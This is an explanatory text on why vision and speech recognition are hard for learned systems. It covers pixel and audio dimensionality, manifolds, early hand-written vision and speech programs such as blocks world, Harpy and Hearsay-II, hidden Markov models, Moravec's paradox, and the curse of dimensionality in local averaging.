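# Why vision and hearing are hard for learned systems: high-dimensional inputs and highly varying functions

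## What seeing and hearing require a system to compute

Machine perception is the part of artificial intelligence that turns images and sound into answers, such as the name of the object in a photograph or the words in a recording. People do this all day without noticing any effort. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) describes people picking out an object from among tens of thousands of possibilities in a fraction of a second, by brain mechanisms that nobody understood at the time. Nobody has managed to write down the rules for doing this as a program. The systems that now recognise objects and transcribe speech well learn from large numbers of examples, and what they learn is stored as a mass of numerical settings that no one can read as rules.

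Much of the difficulty of seeing and hearing comes from the very large number of measurements in an image or a sound, and from how the correct answer depends on them. Nearly all of the measurements can change without affecting the answer, but a change in only a few can alter it.

### Images and sounds as lists of numbers

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in image recognition, is therefore a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), uses the example of an 800 by 600 pixel image, which takes 1.44 million numbers.

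A microphone measures air pressure at regular intervals. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 measurements a second (16 kHz), so a ten-second sentence is 160,000 numbers. Bengio (2007), in *Deep Architectures for Baby AI*, calculates that a 200 by 200 pixel video at 30 frames a second produces 1.2 million numbers every second, even with only one number per pixel. In the eye, about 100 million light-sensitive cells feed about one million output cells, so DiCarlo and Cox treat a single glimpse as a list of roughly a million numbers.

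The length of the list is the input dimension, in the geometric sense of the word. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, so 150,528 numbers fix a point in a space with 150,528 axes. Nobody can picture that space, but the usual formulas for distance and direction still apply in it.

A perception task is then a function, f(x) = y, where x is the list of numbers and y is the answer, such as "cat" or a sequence of words. The correct version of f is the target function. It can't be stored as a table with one row for every possible input, because the table would be far too large. For just 32 pixels that are either black or white, the table needs 2³² rows, about 4.3 billion, which *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) gives as the limit of what one memory chip could hold in 2006. A black-and-white picture of a letter, 20 by 20 pixels,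 has 400 pixels, and the number of possible pictures of that size has 121 digits. So the system needs something much more compact than a table, and it must still give the right answer on pictures that no one has ever taken.

### Changes that matter and changes that do not

When the camera moves a little, every pixel in a picture of a cat may change, but the picture still shows a cat. Li and colleagues list other changes of this kind: lighting, a cluttered background, objects that hide part of the animal, the cat's pose, and differences between cats. The cat's position and size in the image can also change. One object can therefore produce an endless set of images, and DiCarlo and Cox note that, in effect, the same image never falls on the retina twice.

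Speech varies as much. In the doctoral dissertation *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Kim (2025) separates variation caused by the surroundings from variation caused by the speaker. Other voices, engines and music add to the sound, and music can interfere more than steady noise of moderate loudness because it keeps changing. Echoes in a room blur each speech sound into the next. Speakers differ in vocal tract length, age and accent, and the same person sounds different when reading aloud than when chatting.

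These factors do not always vary independently, and a change in one, such as speaking rate, can alter the list of numbers in quite different ways. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) compares individual speakers and finds two ways of talking faster. One speaker articulated every sound distinctly but more quickly, and had the fewest recognition errors of anyone in the study. Another dropped and merged sounds, and the recogniser performed poorly.

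Some small changes to the input do alter the answer. The standard example, from a review of the field by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), compares a white wolf with a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like breed of dog. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may be nearly identical. In speech, "bat" and "pat" differ mainly in how soon the voice starts after the lips open, a difference of a few hundredths of a second.

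Which changes in the input matter depends on the task as well as the signal. A system that transcribes speech can ignore the differences between voices, but one that identifies the speaker needs those differences and can ignore the words. The two systems therefore have to compute different functions of the same recording.

### Examples, and what it means for two inputs to be close

A learning system starts from training examples, which are inputs paired with their correct answers. The aim is to generalise, or to give correct answers for inputs outside those examples. Researchers measure generalisation on a test set of examples not used in training.

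Training examples alone don't determine the answer for a new input, so a learner also needs an assumption about how the new input relates to the old ones. The most natural is the smoothness assumption, that inputs close to each other should get similar answers, or f(x) ≈ f(x′) whenever x ≈ x′. Nearest-neighbour matching is the simplest way to apply it. The program stores every training example, and for a new input it copies the answer of the closest stored example or takes a majority vote among the closest few.

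That leaves the meaning of "distance". A simple choice is to compare two pictures pixel by pixel and add up the differences:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| + |x₂ − x′₂| + … 

For black-and-white pictures, pixel-by-pixel distance counts the pixels that differ. It is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Li and colleagues display a portrait next to three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, and all three are the same distance from the original.

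Bengio and LeCun give the example of a capital U, which has more pixels in common with an O in the same place than with a copy of itself moved sideways. A U five pixels wide and seven tall, with strokes one pixel thick, has 17 black pixels. Adding three more across the top turns it into a squared-off O, so the U and the O differ in 3 pixels. If the U moves one pixel to the right, only four of its black pixels overlap the old letter, so 13 pixels turn white, 13 others turn black, and the two copies differ in 26. A nearest-neighbour program that has stored the U in its old place and an O in the new one would therefore classify the shifted U as an O.

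More examples would help, since the program could store a U in every position. But many other factors vary too, and each one multiplies the number of versions to store.

### The sliding W

The other letter example in Bengio and LeCun is about how a picture changes as its subject moves. As a W slides from left to right past a pixel in the lower half of the frame, the pixel goes from white to black and back four times, once for each stroke.

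Put numbers on it. Suppose the four strokes cross one row of pixels at columns 2, 4, 8 and 10, and the letter moves right one column at a time. The pixel in column 12 is black after two, four, eight and ten steps and white otherwise. The distance between the moved row and the original row also behaves oddly:

| Columns moved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
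| Pixels that differ | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

After one step, the row of pixels is already as far from the original as it can get. After six steps it is closer again, because the first two strokes sit where the last two were. The same holds for the whole letter if the W's middle peak is as tall as its sides, since alternate strokes are parallel. So the pictures of a steadily moving W trace a path in pixel space that keeps bending back on itself instead of moving steadily away from the starting point.

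The path bends sharply. Each step along it is the difference between one picture and the next, and for a crisp letter that difference is zero everywhere except at the edges of the ink. When the letter moves another pixel, its edges fall on other pixels, so successive steps have almost no non-zero entries in common. They are therefore close to perpendicular, and the path turns by nearly a right angle at every step.

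Mathematicians call such a path a manifold, and they use the same word for the surface that replaces it when more than one thing can vary. Here, a manifold is the curved surface in the input space on which related inputs lie, such as all shifted copies of one letter. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the inputs can vary. Sliding a letter sideways is one way, and sliding it up and down is another. Six numbers cover every combination of shifting, stretching, rotating and slanting a flat shape. For handwritten letters, Bengio and LeCun add rubber-sheet distortions, writing styles and stroke widths, which raise the dimension well beyond six. In hearing, all the ways that different people say one word form the same kind of manifold.

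The manifolds of different objects also lie close together and wind around one another. DiCarlo and Cox generated pictures of two faces, 120 by 120 pixels each, with only mild changes of pose, position, size and lighting. The faces formed two tangled surfaces in the resulting space of 14,400 dimensions, which DiCarlo and Cox compare to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The surfaces never touch, so the pixels contain enough information to tell the faces apart, but no flat cut through the space separates the two faces.

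The target function, which labels an input "W" or "not W", must give one answer all along the winding surface of the Ws and the other on the surfaces of other letters that run through the gaps. Along a straight line through that region, the correct answer may switch many times. A function whose output changes direction or sign many times across the region of interest is called highly varying, and approximating it with simple flat pieces takes a great many of them.

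### Many dimensions and many variations are separate difficulties

Bengio and LeCun argue that the difficulty of learning a function depends less on "the number of dimensions" than on "the amount of variation". A function can have many input dimensions and vary little, or have few and vary a lot.

The function that outputs "yes" where sin(x) is positive and "no" where it is negative has a one-dimensional input, but its output flips 95 times as x goes from 0 to 300. A nearest-neighbour program therefore needs at least one example in each of the 96 stretches.

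Deciding whether a 150,528-number photograph is bright or dark overall is the opposite case. The function averages all the numbers and compares the result with a threshold, so its answer changes at most once along any straight line through the input space. A weighted sum with a cut-off is about the easiest kind of function to learn, however many inputs it has.

In *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013) changed how much the pictures varied while keeping the input dimension, the number of pixels, fixed. They rendered pictures of cars and aeroplanes from three-dimensional computer models and classified them with a nearest-neighbour program working on raw pixels. When position, size, lighting and orientation were the same in every picture, a single training picture of each class was enough for good performance. When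 these varied, including by rotation about any axis, the program needed far more examples.

However, the researchers could line the objects up because they had made the pictures themselves, whereas a photograph comes with no record of the angle or the light. The experiment shows where the difficulty lies but does not remove it, and it covers only two classes that look quite different from each other.

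Bengio and LeCun qualify the sine example by noting that the function is hard only for a learner that relies on smoothness. Its formula is very short, so a learner that favoured functions with short descriptions could find it, including all its flips, from a few examples. Variation makes a function hard to learn when only closeness connects one part of the input space with another. If some regularity links the distant parts, a learner that can exploit it doesn't need examples from each one.

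The number of dimensions also matters, because more inputs leave room for more variation. The number of pieces in a function can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which connects this problem to what statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. Images tend to combine many dimensions with high variation. Each object in a cluttered background adds new ways for the picture to vary.

### Layers and depth

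The simplest classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. This divides the input space with one flat cut. LeCun and colleagues observe that no such classifier working on raw pixels could separate the Samoyed from the wolf while grouping the two different-looking Samoyeds together, and that the same is true of any classifier that is not deep.

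A layer computes many weighted sums of its inputs and passes each through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs form a new list of numbers, called a representation, and the next layer does the same to this list instead of the raw input. Depth is the number of such layers between input and answer. Without the non-linear step, a hundred layers could compute no more than one, because weighted sums of weighted sums are themselves weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights in all the layers, a little at a time, to reduce the error on the examples.

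According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer of an image network typically detects edges at particular places and angles, the second detects arrangements of edges, and later layers combine these into parts of objects and then whole objects. Each layer can discard a little irrelevant variation, such as the exact position of an edge, while keeping the relevant information.

Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, measured this for sound. They ran recordings of 50 words, each spoken by 50 people, through a network trained to recognize words, and treated the 50 versions of each word as one manifold. At every layer they estimated how many manifolds a hyperplane could reliably separate per dimension of the representation. This number rose through the network and was highest in the last layers, where the manifolds were smaller and had fewer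 dimensions. It did not rise in an untrained network of the same design or in one trained to identify the speaker, so the effect came from the task and not from the sounds or the architecture. A second system, trained to write out letters rather than choose from a list of words, also separated the words, though less strongly.

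## Programs written by hand, 1950s to 1980s

The builders of the first machines that recognised sights or sounds chose the measurements and wrote the rules for using them, rather than having the machines learn from examples. This worked well on small, tidy problems. In 1952 three engineers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built a circuit that recognised the ten spoken digits. It tracked the two lowest resonances of the voice and compared the track with a stored pattern for each digit. It got 97 to 99 per cent of digits right for the speaker it was tuned to, but had to be retuned for anyone else.

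### A summer's work at MIT

Vision looked like the same sort of job on a larger scale. In July 1966, *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set out a plan for summer workers in the artificial intelligence group that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their programs would first divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones.

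Seymour Papert's 1966 memo on the Summer Vision Project proposed building only "a significant part of a visual system", a task he chose partly because students could work on its pieces separately. People often retell the memo as a joke about scientists who expected to solve vision in one summer, which is a little unfair, although its goals did include naming objects. Papert also saw at the outset that a program could not separate objects from background without a good deal of analysis of their shapes and surfaces. The outline of a cup helps a program recognise the cup, but a program that doesn't yet know it is looking at a cup has trouble deciding which edges belong to the outline.

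Minsky and Papert (1970) still gave the Vision Project its own chapter in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, under the heading "Toward Heterarchical Programs". A heterarchical program could use a guess about the object to look again for a faint edge, so processing no longer ran only from pixels to names.

### Blocks world

Researchers made progress by limiting their programs to scenes of plain, flat-sided blocks under even light, a setting they called the blocks world. Lawrence Roberts wrote the first well-known program of this kind for his doctoral thesis at MIT in 1963. It found the edges in a photograph, fitted straight lines to them, matched the lines to a cube, a wedge or a six-sided prism, and could then draw the scene from another angle.

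In 1971 David Huffman and Max Clowes independently worked out a more general method. Every line in a drawing of solid blocks is either a ridge that sticks out (+), a crease that goes in (−), or a boundary where one surface hides another. A boundary can have the nearer surface on either side, so a line has four possible labels. Lines meet at a few types of junction, such as an L, an arrow or a Y. If no more than three surfaces meet at any corner, there are 208 ways to label the lines at these junctions, but only 18 can occur in a real solid.

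The usual drawing of a cube has nine lines, each with four possible labels, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 ways to label it. Four of these use only the 18 legal junctions: a cube floating free, a cube standing on a floor, and a cube stuck to a wall on its left or its right. In 1972 David Waltz, another MIT doctoral student, extended the method to shadows and cracks, using more than fifty labels. The extra labels often helped, because shadows give more evidence about which surfaces touch.

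All of this began with a perfect line drawing. To get one from a photograph, a program had to do roughly the following:

1. Compare each pixel with its neighbours and mark an edge where the brightness jumps by more than some threshold.
2. Join the marked pixels into straight lines.
3. Find the junctions and label the lines.
4. Collect the lines that belong to one body and match them to a stored shape.

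On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, if the top of a block measures 200 and its side 120, the jump of 80 gives one clean edge in the right place. If a shadow then lowers part of the top to 100, the shadow's edge is a jump of 100, bigger than the jump at the block's own edge. Any threshold low enough to keep the block's edge also keeps the shadow's.

The opposite mistake, missing a line, is worse. If two faces of the cube are equally bright, the line between them disappears, and the Y in the middle of the drawing becomes an L. Each of the L's two lines is also the middle line of an arrow at its other end, so it can only be a ridge or a crease. But every legal L has at least one boundary line. So with one of the drawing's nine lines missing, no legal labelling exists, and the program rejects an ordinary cube as an impossible object.

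Texture produces false edges all over a surface. Wood grain or printed cloth can change brightness by 40 every few pixels. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours removes the grain, but it also removes thin objects and rounds off the corners that step 3 depends on. Occlusion, where one object partly hides another, removes some lines from the drawing and shortens others. For blocks, a T-shaped junction is a fairly safe sign that one edge passes behind another, and the program can extend the hidden edge in a straight line, but this doesn't work for a dog behind a chair, whose outline is curved.

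Clutter makes step 4 harder. A drawing of one cube has nine lines, so there is only one way to choose nine. In a scene with 200 lines, there are about 10¹⁵ ways. Errors in finding lines also compound. If the program finds each line correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets a whole cube right 63 per cent of the time (0.95⁹) and a whole ten-cube scene right about 1 per cent of the time (0.95⁹⁰).

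### One image, many scenes

Even a perfect edge finder would leave a deeper difficulty. A camera maps a point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z to the image position

x = fX/Z, y = fY/Z,

where f is a constant of the lens. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number leaves x and y unchanged. A toy car ten centimetres long at one metre therefore covers as much of the picture as a four-metre car at forty metres. Each pixel fixes only a line of sight, and the surface could lie anywhere along it.

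Brightness is ambiguous too. For a matt surface, it is roughly the surface's reflectance multiplied by the light that reaches it. A measurement of 0.4 could come from pale paint (reflectance 0.8) in half light (0.5) or from darker paint (0.4) in full light (1.0). With one measurement per pixel and at least two unknowns, there is no unique solution. A program can choose a solution only by adding assumptions, such as that surfaces are mostly smooth or that light comes from above. The blocks-world programs relied on the assumption that all objects were flat-sided solids.

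Naming an object requires less than recovering the whole scene. Many combinations of shape and light could have produced any one of DiCarlo and Cox's face pictures, but each picture still matched only one of the faces.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who moved to MIT in the 1970s, tried to replace the field's ad hoc methods with a theory. In *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982, Marr remarked that almost nobody in the 1960s had realised machine vision was difficult. Marr proposed that vision builds a series of descriptions. The primal sketch records edges, bars and blobs. The "2½-D sketch" gives the distance and slant of each visible surface from the viewer's position. The 3-D model describes the object's shape independently of viewpoint, and the system compares it with stored models. Marr also insisted on establishing what a stage should compute, and which facts about the world make the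 answer unique, before asking how to compute it.

That demand helped in the early stages. Marr and Tomaso Poggio wrote a method for finding depth from two eyes' views that assumed each point has one distance and that distance changes smoothly almost everywhere. The last stage worked much less well. Marr built the 3-D models from cylinder-like parts around axes, which suit a human figure in a simple pose. But a crumpled coat has no obvious axes, and no one could reliably extract such parts from ordinary photographs.

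### Speech is not a row of separate sounds

Shankweiler and Fowler, in *Seeking a Reading Machine for the Blind and Discovering the Speech Code*, recount how a government committee asked Haskins Laboratories, an American research institute, to lead work on a reading machine for blinded veterans after the Second World War. The laboratory started from the idea, suggested by spelling, that a spoken word is a string of separate sounds. Its early machines turned each letter into its own distinctive noise. The blind listeners never learned to use the code, and Liberman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, admitted that the researchers were slow to see that speech works well because it does not consist of one sound per letter.

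The reason is co-articulation, in which the tongue, lips and jaw begin the next sound before finishing the current one, so each consonant and vowel changes its neighbours. The effect is visible in a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The vocal tract's resonant frequencies, called formants and numbered from the lowest up, appear as dark bands that slide when the mouth moves from a consonant to a vowel.

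Just, Suslick and colleagues (1978), in *Acoustic cues and psychological processes in the perception of natural stop consonants*, report the standard example of one consonant taking different acoustic forms. The second formant rises from about 2,200 to 2,600 hertz in "dee" and falls from about 1,200 to 700 hertz in "doo", but listeners hear the same "d" in both. Played alone, the two slides sound like different chirps, according to notes from the University of Southern California, and no cut through the syllable isolates the consonant.

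In *Perception of the Speech Code* (1967), Liberman, Cooper, Shankweiler and Studdert-Kennedy concluded that "definable segments of sound do not correspond to segments at the phoneme level". Phonemes are the roughly forty consonants and vowels that distinguish English words. A programmer therefore cannot write a table that lists one sound pattern per phoneme. If a phoneme's sound depends on the phonemes before and after it, the table needs 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 entries, even for a single speaker.

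Besides the sliding formants, listeners can use a consonant's burst of noise as a clue. Just and colleagues cut the slides out of recorded syllables and asked 40 students to name the consonants. The students got 84 per cent right when the remaining burst came before its original type of vowel and 66 per cent when it came before a different vowel, so this clue also depends on context.

Shankweiler and Studdert-Kennedy, two of the 1967 authors, later changed their minds about part of the argument. In *Perception of the Speech Code Revisited*, they and Fowler accept that the signal has no static, separate pieces, but argue that the movements for each phoneme leave overlapping traces that listeners can track without a special decoder. Their view helps explain how a system trained on recordings could find phonemes, but it doesn't support the older plan of slicing the sound and looking up the slices.

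Vowels have a further problem, because speakers differ in size. In 1952 Gordon Peterson and Harold Barney of Bell Labs measured the formants of ten vowels from 76 men, women and children. Some of their averages, in hertz, were:

| Speaker and word | First formant | Second formant |
|---|---|---|
| Men, "hod" | 730 | 1,090 |
| Children, "hawed" | 680 | 1,060 |
| Children, "hod" | 1,030 | 1,370 |

On a plot of the two formants, the men's "hod" is 58 hertz from the children's "hawed" but 410 hertz from the children's "hod". Nearest-neighbour matching on these numbers would get the vowel wrong, much as pixel distance confuses a shifted U with an O. Listeners still identified almost all the words. A 1995 replication with 139 speakers, *Acoustic characteristics of American English vowels*, also found overlapping formants and high intelligibility.

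People recognise words less accurately when the speech is less careful. Fox and Jacewicz (2020), in *Perceptual Separation of Spectrally Overlapping Vowels*, cut words such as "bids" and "beds" out of sentences that 40 people from one Appalachian community had read aloud, and played them to 16 listeners from the same place. For four of the vowels, listeners identified 82 per cent of stressed words and 71 per cent of unstressed ones. For "bides", which local speakers pronounce with a vowel close to the one in "buds", they identified 43 per cent. The sound of a word alone doesn't always identify it, so a recogniser also needs information about which words are likely.

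### The speech understanding programme, 1971–1976

The US defence research agency, ARPA, funded the largest attempt to write that knowledge down. A study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University set the target in 1971. kube-dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, a secondary history, describes how the group first considered a 10,000-word vocabulary over the telephone by 1973, then settled for about 1,000 words in five years. The final target was a system that could handle connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a good microphone and an artificial grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences.

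Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system built at Carnegie Mellon, consisted of separate programs that shared a common data store called the blackboard. Each program was written by someone with a particular kind of expertise. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe how it processed "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", a question a user might ask of a catalogue of computer science papers. One program divided the 2.25 seconds of sound into segments and scored each against 98 phone-like labels. Another grouped segments into classes of syllable. A third looked up which of the 1,011 words in the vocabulary contained such syllables, typically finding about 50 candidates at each position. Others joined words into phrases, checked the grammar and predicted what might come next. A scheduler chose which program to run so that work started from the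 most believable sequences of words and spread outwards.

Hearsay-II had difficulty getting from sound to words. Its first pass found only about 75 per cent of the words the speaker had said, and each correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth among some 20 wrong ones competing for the same stretch of sound. The system could recover because its grammar ruled out most of the wrong combinations.

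Harpy, the other Carnegie Mellon system, relied on a network that its builders compiled in advance. They combined the grammar, the pronunciations of each word and the rules for how words run together into 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours of computing. Every path through the network was a permitted sentence. To recognise speech, Harpy moved through the sound from left to right and kept a set of partial paths, each with a score for how well it matched so far. At every step it extended all the paths and dropped those whose scores fell too far behind the best, a method that Erman and colleagues call beam search. More paths survived where the sound was unclear.

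Erman and colleagues reproduce the results of the 1976 tests:

| System | Speakers | Test sentences | Average choice of next word | Sentences misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5 | 184 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | 1 | 22 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% |
| HWIM | 3 | 124 | 196 | 56% |
| SDC | 1 | 54 | 105 | 76% |

BBN built HWIM, and System Development Corporation built SDC. The tasks for these two systems allowed far more words at each point, so the rows do not rank the systems fairly. Harpy and Hearsay-II shared test data, and Harpy was better and faster. Erman and colleagues attribute this to Harpy's wider search, its better rules for the joins between words, and more time spent on debugging.

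Harpy met the target, but it needed about 80 seconds of computing for each second of speech. Much of its accuracy came from its grammar, which was more restrictive than that of ordinary conversation. Hearsay-II used the same kind of constraint, and in an experiment with 34 sentences its error rose from 5.9 per cent with the tightest combination of vocabulary and grammar to 20.6 per cent with the loosest.

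### Hidden Markov models

Harpy's network came partly from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system in which each step from one node to the next had a probability. Harpy kept the network but left out the probabilities, according to the abstract of the 1976 dissertation *The Harpy speech recognition system*. A group at IBM kept the probabilities and estimated them from recordings.

A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves through states nobody can observe directly. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one state to another. Emission probabilities give the chance that each state produces a given observation. For speech, the states are stages of a sound or word, and the observations are measurements of short slices of the recording.

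Take a toy model of the word "see" with two states, S for the hiss and E for the vowel. The measurements are just "hissy" or "voiced". The model begins in S and must finish in E. At each step it stays in S with probability 0.6 and moves to E with probability 0.4, and once in E it stays there. S produces a hissy slice with probability 0.9 and a voiced one with 0.1. E produces hissy with 0.2 and voiced with 0.8. Suppose the recording is hissy, hissy, voiced. Two paths fit:

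- S, S, E: 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9) × (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.156
- S, E, E: 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.2) × (1.0 × 0.8) = 0.058

The total, 0.213, is the probability of the recording given the word "see". A model for the letter name "E", which has only the vowel state, gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The recording is therefore nearly seven times as probable given "see" as given "E".

The recogniser then weighs the sound against how likely the words are in the first place:

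best words = the W that maximises P(W) × P(sound | W).

P(W) is the language model, estimated from large amounts of text. If the speaker is spelling out a name, and "E" is therefore ten times as likely as "see" beforehand, the product is larger for "E" after all.

Real models have many more paths, but the program can avoid listing them by keeping one running total per state and updating it for each slice, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the recording. When someone speaks slowly, the model stays in a state for longer.

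Training uses the same sums. In the example, the first path accounts for 0.156/0.213, or 73 per cent, of the total, so the training procedure counts the second slice as 73 per cent S and 27 per cent E. It does the same for every slice of every recording, recomputes all the probabilities from these fractional counts, and repeats. Leonard Baum and colleagues had shown in the late 1960s that each round makes the recordings at least as probable as before. Nobody has to mark where the "s" ends, which co-articulation makes unclear. To account for the effect of neighbouring sounds, researchers in the 1980s gave the same phoneme separate models in different contexts, and pooled the contexts that had too few examples.

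Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, dates the statistical approach to about 1972 at IBM, the year Fred Jelinek took over the speech group there. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that management had decided the group would need linguists, and that only four of its members knew anything about speech.

The statistical method won out over phonetic rules for practical reasons. Hearsay-II combined scores from its different programs by what its developers admitted were ad hoc schemes, whereas probabilities multiply in a known way. An expert had to find and rewrite a wrong rule, and the change could upset other rules, while a wrong probability improved with more recordings. The statistical model also kept every possible boundary under consideration until it had scored the whole sentence by one measure.

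The probabilities rested on false assumptions. A hidden Markov model treats each slice as independent of the others once the state is known, although real slices are strongly related. People still chose the phonemes, states and pronunciations, but the probabilities came from real speech. By the end of the 1980s, most of the leading recognisers worked this way.

### Moravec's paradox

By the 1980s, computers played good chess and proved theorems in logic, but could not reliably pick out a cup on a desk. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, gave the best-known description of this contrast in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

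Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for natural selection to build large, efficient machinery for it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and a computer can match them easily. Moravec also blamed slow hardware. He estimated that matching the brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second, while Harpy's computer ran about 350,000 instructions a second. Speed was certainly part of the problem, but a faster computer would still have rejected the cube with a missing line.

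The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up a simpler explanation in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell". People can program arithmetic and chess because they can state the rules, but they can't state how they recognise a face.

Evolutionary age and the difficulty of stating rules both explain why recognizing faces is harder to program than arithmetic, so the useful cases are skills that are recent but hard to explain, or ancient but easy to formulate. Reading handwriting is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for much evolution, yet nobody could write adequate rules for telling a scrawled 4 from a 9. Judging a position in the board game Go is also a recent skill that strong players struggle to explain, and hand-written Go programs stayed weak for decades. Seeing depth with two eyes is ancient, but distance can be calculated with the short formula fB/d, where f is the focal length,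 B is the gap between the eyes and d is how far a point shifts between the two views. Programs could compute depth this way on suitable images in the 1970s.

These cases favour the simpler explanation, with one amendment. The difficulty of programming a skill depends on whether anyone has an explicit rule for it, wherever the rule came from, since nobody discovered the depth formula by introspection. Moravec could reply that reading uses much older visual machinery. That is probably true, but if any recent skill can count as old in this way, a skill's age no longer predicts much about how hard it is to program. Evolution may still explain why perception feels effortless and why people can't learn how it works by introspection.

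### What lasted

Some of these hand-written methods are still in use, mostly where someone could write an exact rule. The projection equations Roberts used still hold. In 1981 Christopher Longuet-Higgins showed that eight matching points in two photographs are generally enough to work out how the camera moved between them, apart from the overall scale. Mapping, film effects and robot navigation use methods based on that result. Waltz's way of eliminating impossible labels became a general technique for solving problems with many constraints, including timetabling.

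Speech recognisers no longer use the rules that phoneticians wrote for reading spectrograms, but many still take a version of the spectrogram as input. Beam search, the method that gave Harpy its advantage, spread well beyond speech. Hand-written pronunciation dictionaries long connected the model of sounds to the model of word sequences, until single trained networks took over all three jobs. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) describes this change.

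## The curse of dimensionality and the first learning machines, 1957 to 1999

In a hidden Markov model, only the probabilities came from examples. A more ambitious plan was to learn everything from examples. The builder would collect inputs with their correct answers, and a general-purpose procedure would find a function connecting them. Statisticians eventually proved that several such procedures, including nearest-neighbour matching, come arbitrarily close to the best possible answers as the number of examples grows without limit. The problem was that they improve slowly as examples are added.

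### Counting cells

Bellman coined the phrase "the curse of dimensionality" in *Dynamic Programming* (1957) to describe a problem in planning. Dynamic programming finds the best sequence of decisions by working backwards from the last one, and it needs a table with a row for every situation that could arise. For a shop with one product and 100 possible stock levels, the table has 100 rows. With ten such products, it has 100¹⁰, or a hundred billion billion.

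Bellman was worried about computing time and storage, but the same arithmetic applies to learning, with examples in place of rows. Dividing the range of each input into 10 cells gives 10ᵈ cells for d inputs. A learner that needs an example in every cell therefore needs ten billion examples for ten inputs, and 10⁴⁰⁰ for a 20 by 20 picture of a letter. Even with only two cells per input, it needs 2⁴⁰⁰ examples for the letter, one for every possible black-and-white picture of that size.

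Larger neighbourhoods don't help much either. Suppose the examples are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, and the neighbourhood is a smaller cube that holds a tenth of them. Its sides have length 0.1 in one dimension, 0.79 in ten and 0.98 in a hundred, so in a hundred dimensions it covers nearly the full range of every input.

### How fast local averaging learns

Local averaging predicts the answer at a point x by averaging the answers of the examples within a distance of about σ, usually with more weight on the closer ones. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, give the standard formula for its expected squared error with n examples in d dimensions:

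error = C₁/(nσ^d) + C₂σ⁴

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term comes from noise in the examples. The number of examples within σ of x is proportional to nσ^d, so averaging their noisy answers leaves a squared error proportional to 1/(nσ^d). The second term comes from the target function changing across the neighbourhood. If the function has a constant slope, the examples on one side of x are too high by as much as those on the other side are too low, and the errors cancel. Errors from curvature don't cancel, and they shift the average by an amount proportional to σ², which becomes σ⁴ when squared.

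A wider neighbourhood shrinks the first term and inflates the second. At the best width the two changes balance, so the derivative with respect to σ is zero:

4C₂σ³ = dC₁/(nσ^(d+1)), which gives σ^(4+d) = dC₁/(4C₂n).

The best σ therefore shrinks as n^(−1/(4+d)). Putting that into either term shows that the error shrinks as n^(−4/(4+d)). To match the error that n₁ examples achieve in one dimension, a learner in d dimensions needs about n₁^((4+d)/5). Here is what that means when n₁ is 100:

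| Dimensions | Error shrinks as | Extra examples to cut the error tenfold | Examples that match 100 in one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−0.8) | 18 times as many | 100 |
| 10 | n^(−0.29) | 3,200 times as many | 400,000 |
| 100 | n^(−0.038) | 10²⁶ times as many | 4 × 10⁴¹ |

A camera that had taken a billion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have about 4 × 10²⁶ pictures. The last column is rough because it treats C₁ and C₂ as the same in every dimension. In practice they change, but this doesn't affect the exponents.

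Nearest-neighbour classifiers also need many more examples as the number of input dimensions, d, grows. Bengio and colleagues cite a 1998 result that, for a large number of examples n, the gap between the classifier's error and its eventual level shrinks as n^(−2/d). Halving that gap takes 32 times as many examples in ten dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as many in a hundred.

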